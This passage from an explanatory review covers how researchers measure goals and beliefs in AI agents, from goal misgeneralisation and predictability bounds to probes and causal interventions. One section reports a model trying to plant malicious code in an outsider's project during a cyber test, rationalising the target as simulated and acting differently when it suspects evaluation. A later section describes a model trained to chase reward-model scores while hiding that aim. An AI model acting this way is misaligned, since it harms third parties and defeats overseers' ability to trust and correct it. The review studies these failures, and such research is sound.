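The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Ranking them by how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down gave a similar order, except for the Gemini models. A model's score on one task is therefore some guide to its diligence on another. But all the tasks involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the measure properly would take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

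Attributing the shortfall to unwillingness also requires assumptions. One is that the model understands how the parts of the task fit together. The logs show that the models nearly always had the right general approach, which supports this assumption. Another is that the model has no competing aim. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and a model that balances accuracy against speed could be pursuing both goals well. The score measures only how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt, so it can't identify a goal the model acquired in training, which is what a safety researcher would most like to know.

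### Whether the measure describes the system or the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that their measure of goal-directedness is 0 for any outcome a system cannot affect, which seems to resolve the case. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze, so every mouse in it is maximally goal-directed towards cheese.

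This complaint is fair if we treat the number as the strength of a desire, but it matters less if we read the number as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say we should. An empty maze provides no evidence about what a mouse wants, and the same mouse may score 0.69 once there is cheese in the maze.

It is harder to determine how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. A record of successful runs is not enough to tell which of these goals the mouse has. Any goal can be made more specific by adding another condition. For example, a tennis player may want to win a match or to win it by a certain margin.

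Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the usual diagrams assume a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the number of possible strategies soon becomes unmanageable. An experimenter can avoid this by scripting the second mouse's behaviour, but the people and other agents that an AI agent works with aren't scripted.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. They are right that the score depends on choices the researcher makes. Two researchers who list different outcomes may get different scores for the same mouse without either being mistaken.

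Relative fit is still testable, because "any cheese" and "this piece of cheese" predict different behaviour when somebody swaps the cheese for another piece. Once the researchers have fixed the outcomes, the decision rule and a set of new mazes, the new runs determine which description predicts better. Dennett's standard for attributing a goal is also predictive usefulness, so a finding about fit is the relevant evidence on his view. However, such tests cover only goals that somebody has thought to compare, and two goals that fit equally well in every maze so far may differ in one that matters later.

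### Goals that fit training equally well

In a well-known case reported in 2022, Langosco and co-workers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it and carried on to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skill at running and jumping but used it to go to the wrong place.

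"Reach the coin" and "go right" predicted the same behaviour in training. The maze with cheese shows how this affects MacDermott and colleagues' score. In the table, one utility function favours getting the cheese and the other favours being at the right-hand end.

| Mouse | Cheese on either side: score for cheese | Cheese on either side: score for right | Cheese always on the right: score for cheese | Cheese always on the right: score for right |
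|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the cheese is always on the right, a researcher cannot tell from the scores whether a mouse wants cheese or just goes right, however many runs she records. A few runs with the cheese elsewhere would help. If the cheese is on the right in 95% of runs, a mouse that always goes right still scores 0.69 for going right, but only 0.49 for cheese.

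Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. The agent's behaviour on the training levels is equally probable under both goals, so the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds, however many of those levels we observe. Suppose somebody then moves the coin, and an agent that wants the coin would collect it 90% of the time, while one that wants to go right would collect it 10% of the time. If the agent fails to collect the coin on three levels in a row, the odds in favour of "go right" increase by a factor of 9³, or 729.

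An agent that runs past the coin might still have the intended goal of reaching coins, but mistakenly believe that this isn't one because it learned to recognise a coin only when there is a wall beside it. To distinguish this agent from one that is simply going right, a researcher could place one coin beside a wall in the middle of the level and another in the open. If the agent stops at the first and ignores the second, it is not simply going right.

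Levine cites experiments by Langosco and colleagues as evidence that an agent trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its utility function. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes a system only in the situations it visits. They suggest that researchers might do better by working out which algorithm a network has learned. In a later grid-world study, researchers decode an agent's plans as well as scoring its moves.

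### How much observed behaviour rules out

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict its choices, because they also depend on what the agent expects to happen. Bellot and colleagues ask how much uncertainty this leaves. They assume that the agent has a world model, a set of equations linking its decision, the circumstances and the outcome. They also assume that it picks the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The observer can see the decisions, the circumstances and the utility Y, which lies between 0 and 1, but not the world model.

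The observer also assumes that the agent is grounded. This means that for every decision d in the training environment, the agent's probabilities for the observable variables V are correct:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V)

The hat marks the agent's own probabilities. Grounding is a generous assumption because it gives the agent perfect knowledge of what each decision leads to in training.

When the environment changes, the agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because every world model that fits the observations makes that decision worse than some alternative. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

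#### Two world models that fit the same data

Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is. The observer sees only whether the patient recovers and a blood-pressure reading Z, which is 1 or 0. The observer wants to predict which treatment the AI will choose for patients who also take a second drug that sets Z to 1. In the table, 1 means recovery and 0 means no recovery.

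| Patient type | Z without the drug | Without the drug: A | Without the drug: B | With the drug, world model 1: A | With the drug, world model 1: B | With the drug, world model 2: A | With the drug, world model 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
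| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Without the drug, both world models give the same results, and an AI with either model prefers B. With the drug, an AI with model 1 still prefers B, by 0.8 to 0.2, but an AI with model 2 prefers A, by 0.8 to 0.4. The models differ only for patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose reading was 0 in training. No amount of training data shows what happens to those patients when their reading is 1.

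#### The condition for ruling a decision out

Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues states exactly when the observer can exclude a decision. Suppose the change sets the variables Z to the value z, and the agent can see some characteristics c of the case. The observer can rule out decision e if and only if there is another decision d for which

E_d(Y | c, z) P_d(c, z) / [P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)] > [E_e(Y | c, z) P_e(c, z) + 1 − P_e(z)] / [P_e(c, z) + 1 − P_e(z)]

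The left side is d's lowest expected utility across all world models that fit the data, and the right side is e's highest. The observer can exclude e only if d's worst case is better than e's best case.

In the medical example the AI sees no other characteristics, so both denominators equal 1. Patients whose reading was already 1 keep the results they had. The others could all recover or all fail to recover. For B, two of the five types had a reading of 1 and recovered, so its worst case is 0.4. For A, only type 1 had a reading of 1 and did not recover, so its best case is 0.8. Since 0.4 is less than 0.8, the observer cannot rule out A. The worst case for A is 0.2 and the best case for B is 1, so the observer cannot rule out B either.

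The observations still narrow the range of possible values for B's expected utility minus A's, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8.

The formula also shows that a strong preference in training makes the AI predictable only if the new situation was common there. Among patients with a reading of 1, B cures everyone and A cures half. If a share q of patients had that reading in training, the worst case for B would be a cure rate of q, and the best case for A would be 0.5q + 1 − q. The observer could rule out A if q exceeded two-thirds, but in the example it is 0.4. Even if B cured all of these patients and A none, q would have to exceed one-half.

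#### Weaker assumptions

Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something about Z has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision. More information about the new environment may not be enough either. In one version of the example, the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have a reading of 1, and Bellot and colleagues' bounds still don't rule out either treatment. Observations from several environments can tighten the bounds.

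The agent might also have learned a goal that only resembles the observed utility, as the CoinRun agent apparently did. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases that count as healthy. The lower limit on B's advantage over A then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If nothing connects the two notions, the limit is −1 and the data are useless.

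These are worst-case results. An observer may be unable to rule out A even if A is unlikely. A doctor might find Model 2 medically absurd, and anyone willing to put a prior on world models could give the probability of each choice. But the prediction would then depend on the prior, which needs its own support. The results also assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to a single world model. That assumption is doubtful for language models because they give inconsistent probabilities in separate chats.

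Experiments can reveal an agent's beliefs when passive observation does not. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that respond almost optimally to a wide range of changes in their environment. For example, suppose an agent knows that treatment A cures 60% of all patients and that treatment B works only on people with a certain gene. The experimenter tells the agent what share of patients have the gene, and raises that share until the agent switches from A to B. If it switches at 75%, it must believe that B cures 80% of people with the gene, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The theorem shows that enough such experiments reveal an approximate causal model of everything that bears on the agent's utility.

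The method works only if the experimenter knows the utility function, because different combinations of beliefs and utilities can produce the same behaviour, as they did for the two umbrella walkers. An agent that also cared about B's side effects would switch later, and an experimenter who didn't know this would underestimate its confidence in B.

### A replayed security incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had to distinguish a bad goal from a false belief after an incident in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)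 that the test ran with internet access and without the cyber safeguards on its general-release models, and that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had treated the maintainer as a simulated character. It may have been willing to respect the limits of the test but wrong about the facts, or it might have attacked even a person it knew to be real. The original record fits both explanations, but they predict different behaviour once the model learns that the maintainer is real.

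Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation to find out. The model resumed its task from a summary of earlier work, to which they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 additions the model continued the attack in every run. When the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

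This is strong evidence against a simple mistake of fact. Let p be the model's probability that the target is real, h the disutility of harming a real person, and g the utility of completing the task. An expected-utility agent attacks if g > p × h. With g = 1 and h = 4, it should stop attacking once p passes 0.25. If the model still attacks when p is close to 1, either h is no greater than g or the decision does not depend on p.

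Several explanations remain. Mythos 5 may have acted on a different belief from the one it stated when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the further the model got with the task, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. All of its clearly invalid arguments on the question favoured the conclusion that let it continue. The researchers describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning". If they are right, the model did have a false belief, but pursuing the task produced it, so giving the model more facts would be a poor way to correct it.

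Another possible reason the model did not knowingly harm anyone in the replay is that it recognised the replay as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for this reason. They think the problem is much smaller for Mythos 5, which stated in fewer than 10% of runs on a larger set of simulated tasks that its tool results were fabricated.

A third possibility is that the model did not weigh harm at all and was following a learned habit of persisting with a task, much as the CoinRun agent kept running. Between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. But written reasoning may be incomplete, so the absence of harm from it is weak evidence that the model did not weigh harm.

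When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. A model that persisted purely out of habit would not have stopped so readily. The result is consistent with a model that gives weight to instructions and little to harm, but also with one that took the instruction as better evidence about the scope of the test than the facts it already had. A useful follow-up would be to offer the model a harmless way to complete the task that takes slightly more work. If it chose the harmless way more often when told that the target was real, it must give some weight to harm.

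Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. A model that respects the limits and one that respects them only when it suspects a test would both produce these low rates, just as an agent trying to reach the coin and one trying to go right would both have succeeded in training.

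GPT-5.5 also made no attempt to deliver malicious code, but the reasons it wrote down were mostly practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. If these stated reasons are accurate, removing the obstacles should lead to more attacks by GPT-5.5 but not by Opus 5.5. Researchers could test this by repeating the scenarios without them.

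## Evidence from inside the network

The reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its choice. Yamin and colleagues also found that models' decisions draw on information that their stated probabilities leave out. Researchers can look for this missing information by recording the network's internal activity. Unlike psychologists, they can also change that activity and rerun exactly the same case, which is the kind of test needed for a mechanistic claim.

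### How probes and causal interventions work

A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network modifies. A probe is a small separate model that predicts some quantity from these numbers. The simplest kind is linear:

estimate = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers choose w and b to fit cases where they know the right value, then test the probe on new cases.

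An accurate probe shows that the quantity can be computed from the activations, but not that the network computes it. Suppose a network implements the two-entry umbrella table from the first section, and its only internal number x is 1 under dark clouds and 0 under any other sky. The probe 0.03 + 0.28x then gives the Bayesian posterior for rain every morning, but the network contains no probabilities, because they come from the probe's coefficients.

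In a causal intervention, researchers change the activations and check what happens to the output. Patching replaces some activations with values from other runs. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations.

Interventions can mislead too. Setting x to 1 on a clear morning makes the table's network output "carry", just as raising a real belief in rain would. But suppose the cost of carrying the umbrella rises from 1 to 2, so that carrying it is worthwhile only if the probability of rain exceeds 0.4. A network that uses a belief about rain should now output "leave" when the injected belief is 0.31 and "carry" when it is 0.5. The table's network outputs "carry" either way. An intervention is therefore much better evidence of a belief if researchers have predicted how its effect depends on the belief's value and on the payoffs.

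### Recommending flights

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, by Tsvilodub and colleagues, applies both methods to a complete decision problem designed by Qiu and co-workers. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a traveller, then learns which one the traveller preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The traveller gives each feature a fixed weight between −1 and 1, which the assistant doesn't know, and a flight's utility is the weighted sum of its features.

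An ideal Bayesian assistant updates its beliefs about the weights after every round and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility. In an invented example, features are scaled from 0 to 1, and the assistant expects a weight of −0.6 for price, −0.2 for duration and 0 for every other feature. A cheap, slow flight with a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.9 has an expected utility of −0.30, and a fast, expensive flight with a price of 0.8 and a duration of 0.1 has an expected utility of −0.50, so the assistant recommends the cheap flight. If it expected a weight of −1 for duration, the utilities would be −1.02 and −0.58, and it would recommend the fast flight.

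Tsvilodub and colleagues compared two fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The "Bayes-trained" version learned to imitate the ideal assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. The "answer-trained" version learned to predict the flight the traveller really preferred. Their training was otherwise identical. Even the ideal assistant picked the preferred flight only 81% of the time in the fifth round, because four earlier choices don't fully reveal the traveller's preference weights.

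The study sets four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker, each harder to meet than the last:

| Requirement | Measure | Bayes-trained | Answer-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts Bayesian | Agreement with the ideal assistant's recommendation (chance is 0.33) | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Represents the beliefs | Divergence of the decoded prior from the ideal one (0 is a perfect match) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Acts on the beliefs | Correct responses to an injected belief (never changing scores 0.5) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
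| Computes the choice from the beliefs | Agreement gained by applying the expected-utility formula to the decoded beliefs | 0.02 | 0.09 |

#### Behaviour and decoded beliefs

Without fine-tuning, Gemma agreed with the ideal assistant about as often as random guessing would. Reordering the evidence made no significant difference to the fine-tuned models, as Bayes' rule requires. The Bayes-trained model's mistakes were closer than the answer-trained model's to those of a noisy expected-utility maximiser. When it disagreed with the ideal assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the third choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the answer-trained model.

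Both models put more probability on their top-ranked flight than the ideal assistant did. The Bayes-trained model's average was 0.74, compared with the assistant's 0.46. The researchers therefore set the assistant's softmax parameter β to 4, the whole number that fitted best, to compare the full probabilities. This choice was post hoc, but it doesn't affect the agreement of 0.84, because β never changes which flight ranks first.

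The probes estimated the probability the model assigned to each possible weight. From around the 15th of Gemma's 42 layers, they could decode these probabilities from both fine-tuned models, and more accurately from the Bayes-trained one. Probes on the original Gemma did little better than a uniform guess, which had a divergence of between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. Fine-tuning must therefore have added most of what the probes found. But the models did not reliably make better choices in cases where the decoded probabilities were closer to the ideal.

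#### Injecting and swapping beliefs

To test whether the models used these beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues injected new ones. For a strong dislike of long flights, for example, they averaged the activations from the 500 training cases in which the ideal assistant held that belief most strongly. They then blended this average v into the model's own activations h in equal parts:

h′ = 0.5h + 0.5v

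They did so in eight layers and over more than 30 tokens, starting from the traveller's latest choice. The ideal assistant would change its recommendation in about a third of cases if it held the new belief. The score is the average of how often the model switched to the right flight when it should have switched and how often it kept its recommendation when it should have.

The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77, and a random vector of the same size barely affected it. Even in this model, injecting the belief into the upper layers had no useful effect, although probes could still decode the belief accurately there.

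The answer-trained model's score of 0.52 suggests that it hardly used its beliefs. But the researchers had tuned the strength, layers and tokens of the intervention on the Bayes-trained model, and other settings might have worked better on the answer-trained one. When they repeated the experiment with other companies' models, the effect was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B and close to zero in Qwen 2.5 7B, even though Bayesian training had made both agree more often with the ideal assistant.

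Giving the answer-trained Gemma model the Bayes-trained model's beliefs raised its score from 0.52 to 0.61, while the opposite swap lowered the Bayes-trained model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. Tsvilodub and colleagues infer that the Bayes-trained model has better beliefs and also uses them better, since its beliefs alone did not raise the other model's score to 0.77. Alternatively, the two models may encode the same belief slightly differently, so that each uses the other's version less well, which could explain the drop in the Bayes-trained model's score but not the rise in the answer-trained model's.

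#### From beliefs to choices

To test the last requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues put each model's decoded beliefs into the expected-utility formula. For the Bayes-trained model, the resulting recommendations agreed with the ideal assistant 86% of the time, barely more often than the model's own recommendations did. For the answer-trained model, the formula raised agreement from 69% to 78%, so the decoded beliefs contained useful information about the traveller that the model's own recommendations didn't reflect. The contrast was similar in Llama, but in Qwen the formula raised agreement by about the same amount for both models.

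This calculation took place outside the network. It shows that the Bayes-trained Gemma turns its beliefs into choices about as well as the formula would, but the network may use a different method to make those choices.

Support weakened as the requirements became stricter, partly because a system can meet the earlier requirements and still fail the later ones. Many different beliefs lead to the same recommendation, and a network can encode a belief without using it. The relevant information is also spread over many tokens and layers, so an edit may change only part of it.

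How the model gathers evidence may be one reason for this spread. The researchers restricted which earlier tokens the Bayes-trained model could draw on. Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when the model could only pass a belief from one round to the next, and to 0.68 when it could only collect the evidence from all rounds at once. The model therefore seems to reread the evidence more than it revises a stored posterior. Because the interventions replaced only the prior, they don't test whether the network multiplies it by a likelihood, which Bowers and Davis require of a Bayesian algorithm.

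### Belief states in next-token predictors

Another line of research starts from a theory of what any good predictor should represent. Imagine a machine that moves between hidden states and prints a letter at each step. An ideal observer keeps track of the belief state η, which lists the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. After the letter x, Bayes' rule gives

η′ = η T(x) / P(x)

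T(x) is a table of the probabilities that the machine, starting from each state, prints x and moves to each other state. P(x) is the probability the observer gave to x.

The belief state can contain more than a forecast of the next letter. Suppose a machine stays in one of three states forever. It always prints F in state A, always prints Q in state B, and prints either letter with equal probability in state C. An observer who is certain of C and one who is evenly divided between A and B both expect F with probability 0.5. After seeing one F, the first observer still expects F with probability 0.5, but the second expects it with probability 1. If a probe can tell two such belief states apart, the network must represent more than its forecast of the next letter.

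Shai and co-workers tested the theory in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on letters generated by a machine with three hidden states. The possible belief states for this machine form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle, and a linear readout of the trained network's activations closely reproduced that fractal. The shape is meaningful because, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains, two texts that lead to nearby belief states must also lead to similar predictions. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) extends the experiment to study how the representation depends on scale.

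Small networks can also apply what they learn to sequences longer than those they were trained on. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a transformer with 2.7 million weights, trained on sequences of 20 symbols. Up to that length, the uncertainty of its forecasts differed from the exact Bayesian value by less than 0.0001 bits on average. At 50 symbols, the error was only 0.03 bits. This evidence comes from the network's outputs rather than its internal workings, but a network that had memorised its training sequences would have done much worse on the longer ones.

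Researchers had trained all these networks on the process being tested. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six ordinary language models on 40 processes, 30 of them newly designed. Each model read 20,000 letters in its prompt. For each sequence, a probe learned from 1,000 later positions and predicted the belief state at 4,000 others. At the best layer, the probes explained 83% to 99% of the variance, depending on the model and the process. They explained almost none when the researchers shuffled the belief states or replaced them with random ones.

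The probes' high scores alone are not conclusive, because probes did surprisingly well on most kinds of process even when the researchers used sequences in which each letter was independent of the others. Stronger evidence comes from the probes' advantage over simpler explanations, which was largest where the theory predicted. In one family of processes, the belief state contains exactly the same information as the forecast of the next letter, so probes should have no advantage over a calculation from the correct forecast, and they had none.

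Balcells and colleagues also replaced the activations at the last ten positions with those for a different belief state. The models' forecasts moved towards those the new belief implied. Injecting an unrelated belief did not have this effect. It is unclear whether the information that goes beyond the next letter affects later predictions, and the researchers had selected processes that the models could predict well. Within those limits, this is the best evidence so far that ordinary language models hold and use something like a Bayesian posterior.

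### Free choices in interpretability

Balcells and colleagues used a theory to derive the quantity to look for. Many interpretability researchers choose it themselves, along with the layer, the token, the type of probe and the strength of any intervention. These choices raise the same problem as free priors in cognitive science. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) observe that most interpretability research studies which parts of a network do what, and that little of it starts from the problem the whole system solves. Knowing what that problem is would limit which concepts are worth looking for.

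Searching many places also makes a spurious success likely. Tsvilodub and colleagues probed 43 stages of the network at each of three tokens, for a total of 129 places. If each place had an independent 5% chance of a spurious success, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^129, or 99.9%. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring layers are not independent, and the pattern the study reports continues across many layers. But a study that reports only its best layer should choose that layer using one set of cases and measure the result on another.

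It is harder to check whether a probe's label is correct. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses probes that told true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy. On negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when they had seen other negated sentences in training. The probes had found something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences. Other properties could also coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. The same problem arises with the agent that learned to run right because the coin was always on the right.

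#### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe is reading grammar or memorising words. For example, to check a probe that reads each word's part of speech, researchers give every word a random part of speech and train the same kind of probe on these labels. If the probe does almost as well on this control task, it may be memorising words. The difference between its two accuracies is called its selectivity.

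*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption Hewitt and Liang made in this test, that activations cannot contain information about random labels. If activations identify a word, they also determine whatever label the researchers gave it. The paper's method scored 74% on a control task and only 20 points more on the real one, although other tests suggested that it was a selective probe.

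A control is more informative when it targets a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's reasoning would succeed. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

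#### Predicted interventions and standards for belief

A control task can show that a probe reads something in the network, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention. Before intervening, researchers should state which outputs will change, what they will change to, and which will stay the same. Tsvilodub and colleagues' score requires these predictions because it penalises both predicted changes that don't happen and changes that weren't predicted. Comparing the result with that of a random intervention of equal size then shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network at all.

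Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for calling a representation a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: they fit together logically and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding them works across different subjects.
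- Use: the model relies on them to decide what to output.

The Bayes-trained Gemma does fairly well on accuracy if we judge it against the ideal assistant's beliefs, and it partly meets the standard of use. Its beliefs don't depend on the order of the evidence, which is one kind of coherence. Nobody has tested uniformity across domains, because every case concerned flights.

Use is particularly hard to test outside such a task. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help a model whether it aims to deceive or to tell the truth, so the effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goal.

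### Goals set by the prompt

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied goals and beliefs together in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids to reach a goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and the model could see the whole grid as text. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change the model's performance, so a habit such as "go right" cannot explain its success.

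A key had more influence on the model's moves. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. When one of two equally short paths had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training that keys usually help in games. But the prompt also explained that keys open doors, so the model may have been responding to the instructions. Repeating the experiment without that instruction would help to distinguish the effect of training from the effect of the prompt.

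#### Decoding a map and a plan

Arghal and colleagues then looked for a map of the grid in the activations. On 11-by-11 grids, a two-layer probe correctly identified the contents of 76% of squares, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurred, but the estimated positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids.

If the model acts on a blurred map, some of its mistakes should be correct moves on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the decoded one. This suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal with false beliefs about where things were. However, in an open grid two of the four possible moves usually lead towards the goal, so many mistakes would also be right on an unrelated map. The real grid also accounted for more of the model's moves than the decoded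 map did (about 87% versus 82%, averaged over grid sizes). The decoded map did better than the real grid when it could include up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but extra candidates make almost any move easier to account for.

Another probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves. It predicted the first move correctly 42% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves all correctly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Guessing is an easy baseline to beat because paths often continue in a straight line, so a rule that repeats the most likely first move would be a fairer comparison.

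Interventions did not confirm that the model used any of this. The researchers patched in activations from runs in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, so that a different move was best. Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once always changed it, but when the patch covers the part of the prompt that describes the grid, this is much like showing the model a different grid.

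#### Sub-goals in a coding task

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found much stronger causal evidence. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B prompts that listed two to four operations to program in order, such as checking a list for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, whose output encoded the next operation. They could read this encoding a few tokens before the model began to write the code. When they copied it from a Python program into a C++ program, the model wrote code for the same operation in C++ up to 96% of the time. The encoding must therefore specify the operation, not just the words to write.

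These 122 heads could pass on the instructions without any other heads in the upper layers. But when the researchers blocked only these 122, the model still did most tasks, and its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250. A network can have several routes to the same result, so if removing a component changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the component normally does nothing.

Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what the 250 heads read in the task description and left the finished code as it was. In about 94% of cases the model switched to the operation in the substituted description, so it had not stored its goal and carried it forward. It apparently keeps rereading the instructions and comparing them with what it has already written. Some philosophers would not call this a goal because no single state persists until the work is done, while others require only that the network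 represent the goal whenever it acts on it. What matters for prediction is that changing the instructions changes the goal.

### Goals that a model brings with it

Most of this evidence concerns beliefs about material in the prompt or goals stated there. The beliefs in the flight study are about a traveller's preferences, not the model's own. In the grid and coding studies, the prompt gives the model its goal. Very little of the evidence concerns the goals that matter most for safety, which are those a model acquired in training and would pursue without instructions.

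Sen Sharma and colleagues took a small step in this direction. They applied their method to a model that gave harmful advice on many subjects after being fine-tuned on risky financial advice. When a user complained about her husband, the readout included a reference to drastic action before the model began its reply. The researchers give only a few such examples, and the readouts did not always match the replies.

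Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, because they studied choices that models make without being told what to prefer. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and fitted utilities to the choices as Mazeika and colleagues had done. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activations at the end of its prompt. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. It remained above 0.8 when the tasks came from a topic left out of the probe's training. A probe trained on a separate model that only encodes the content of text predicted the utilities less accurately.

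The probe's scores also changed with the model's preferences. Gemma normally prefers harmless tasks to harmful ones, and the probe gave harmless tasks higher scores. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, the same harmful tasks scored higher than before. The researchers then added the probe's weights to the activations for one task and subtracted them from the activations for the other. Gemma chose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on which task got the addition. Using a random vector of the same size had no effect.

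This is good evidence that Gemma represents how favourable a task is and uses that representation to choose. Whether it amounts to a goal is less clear. The same intervention had no comparable effect on Qwen. Unrelated directions in the activations, besides the one the probe found, also tracked preferences, at least on tasks like those used to train the probes. A prompt can reverse the preferences, so they seem to belong to the character the model is playing rather than to the network as a whole. The experiments also concern which of two tasks the model performs, and Zhou and Ackerman found that similar preferences had no reliable effect on effort. A useful test would be to make the network represent a promised outcome as more valuable and see whether the model works harder for it.

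### Audits in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows for certain what goals an ordinary model has, so a researcher who claims to have found one has nothing to check the claim against. One solution is to implant a goal and see whether investigators can find it. In 2025 Marks and co-workers at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, the programs that score answers during training, would rate highly. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model, and three found the objective.

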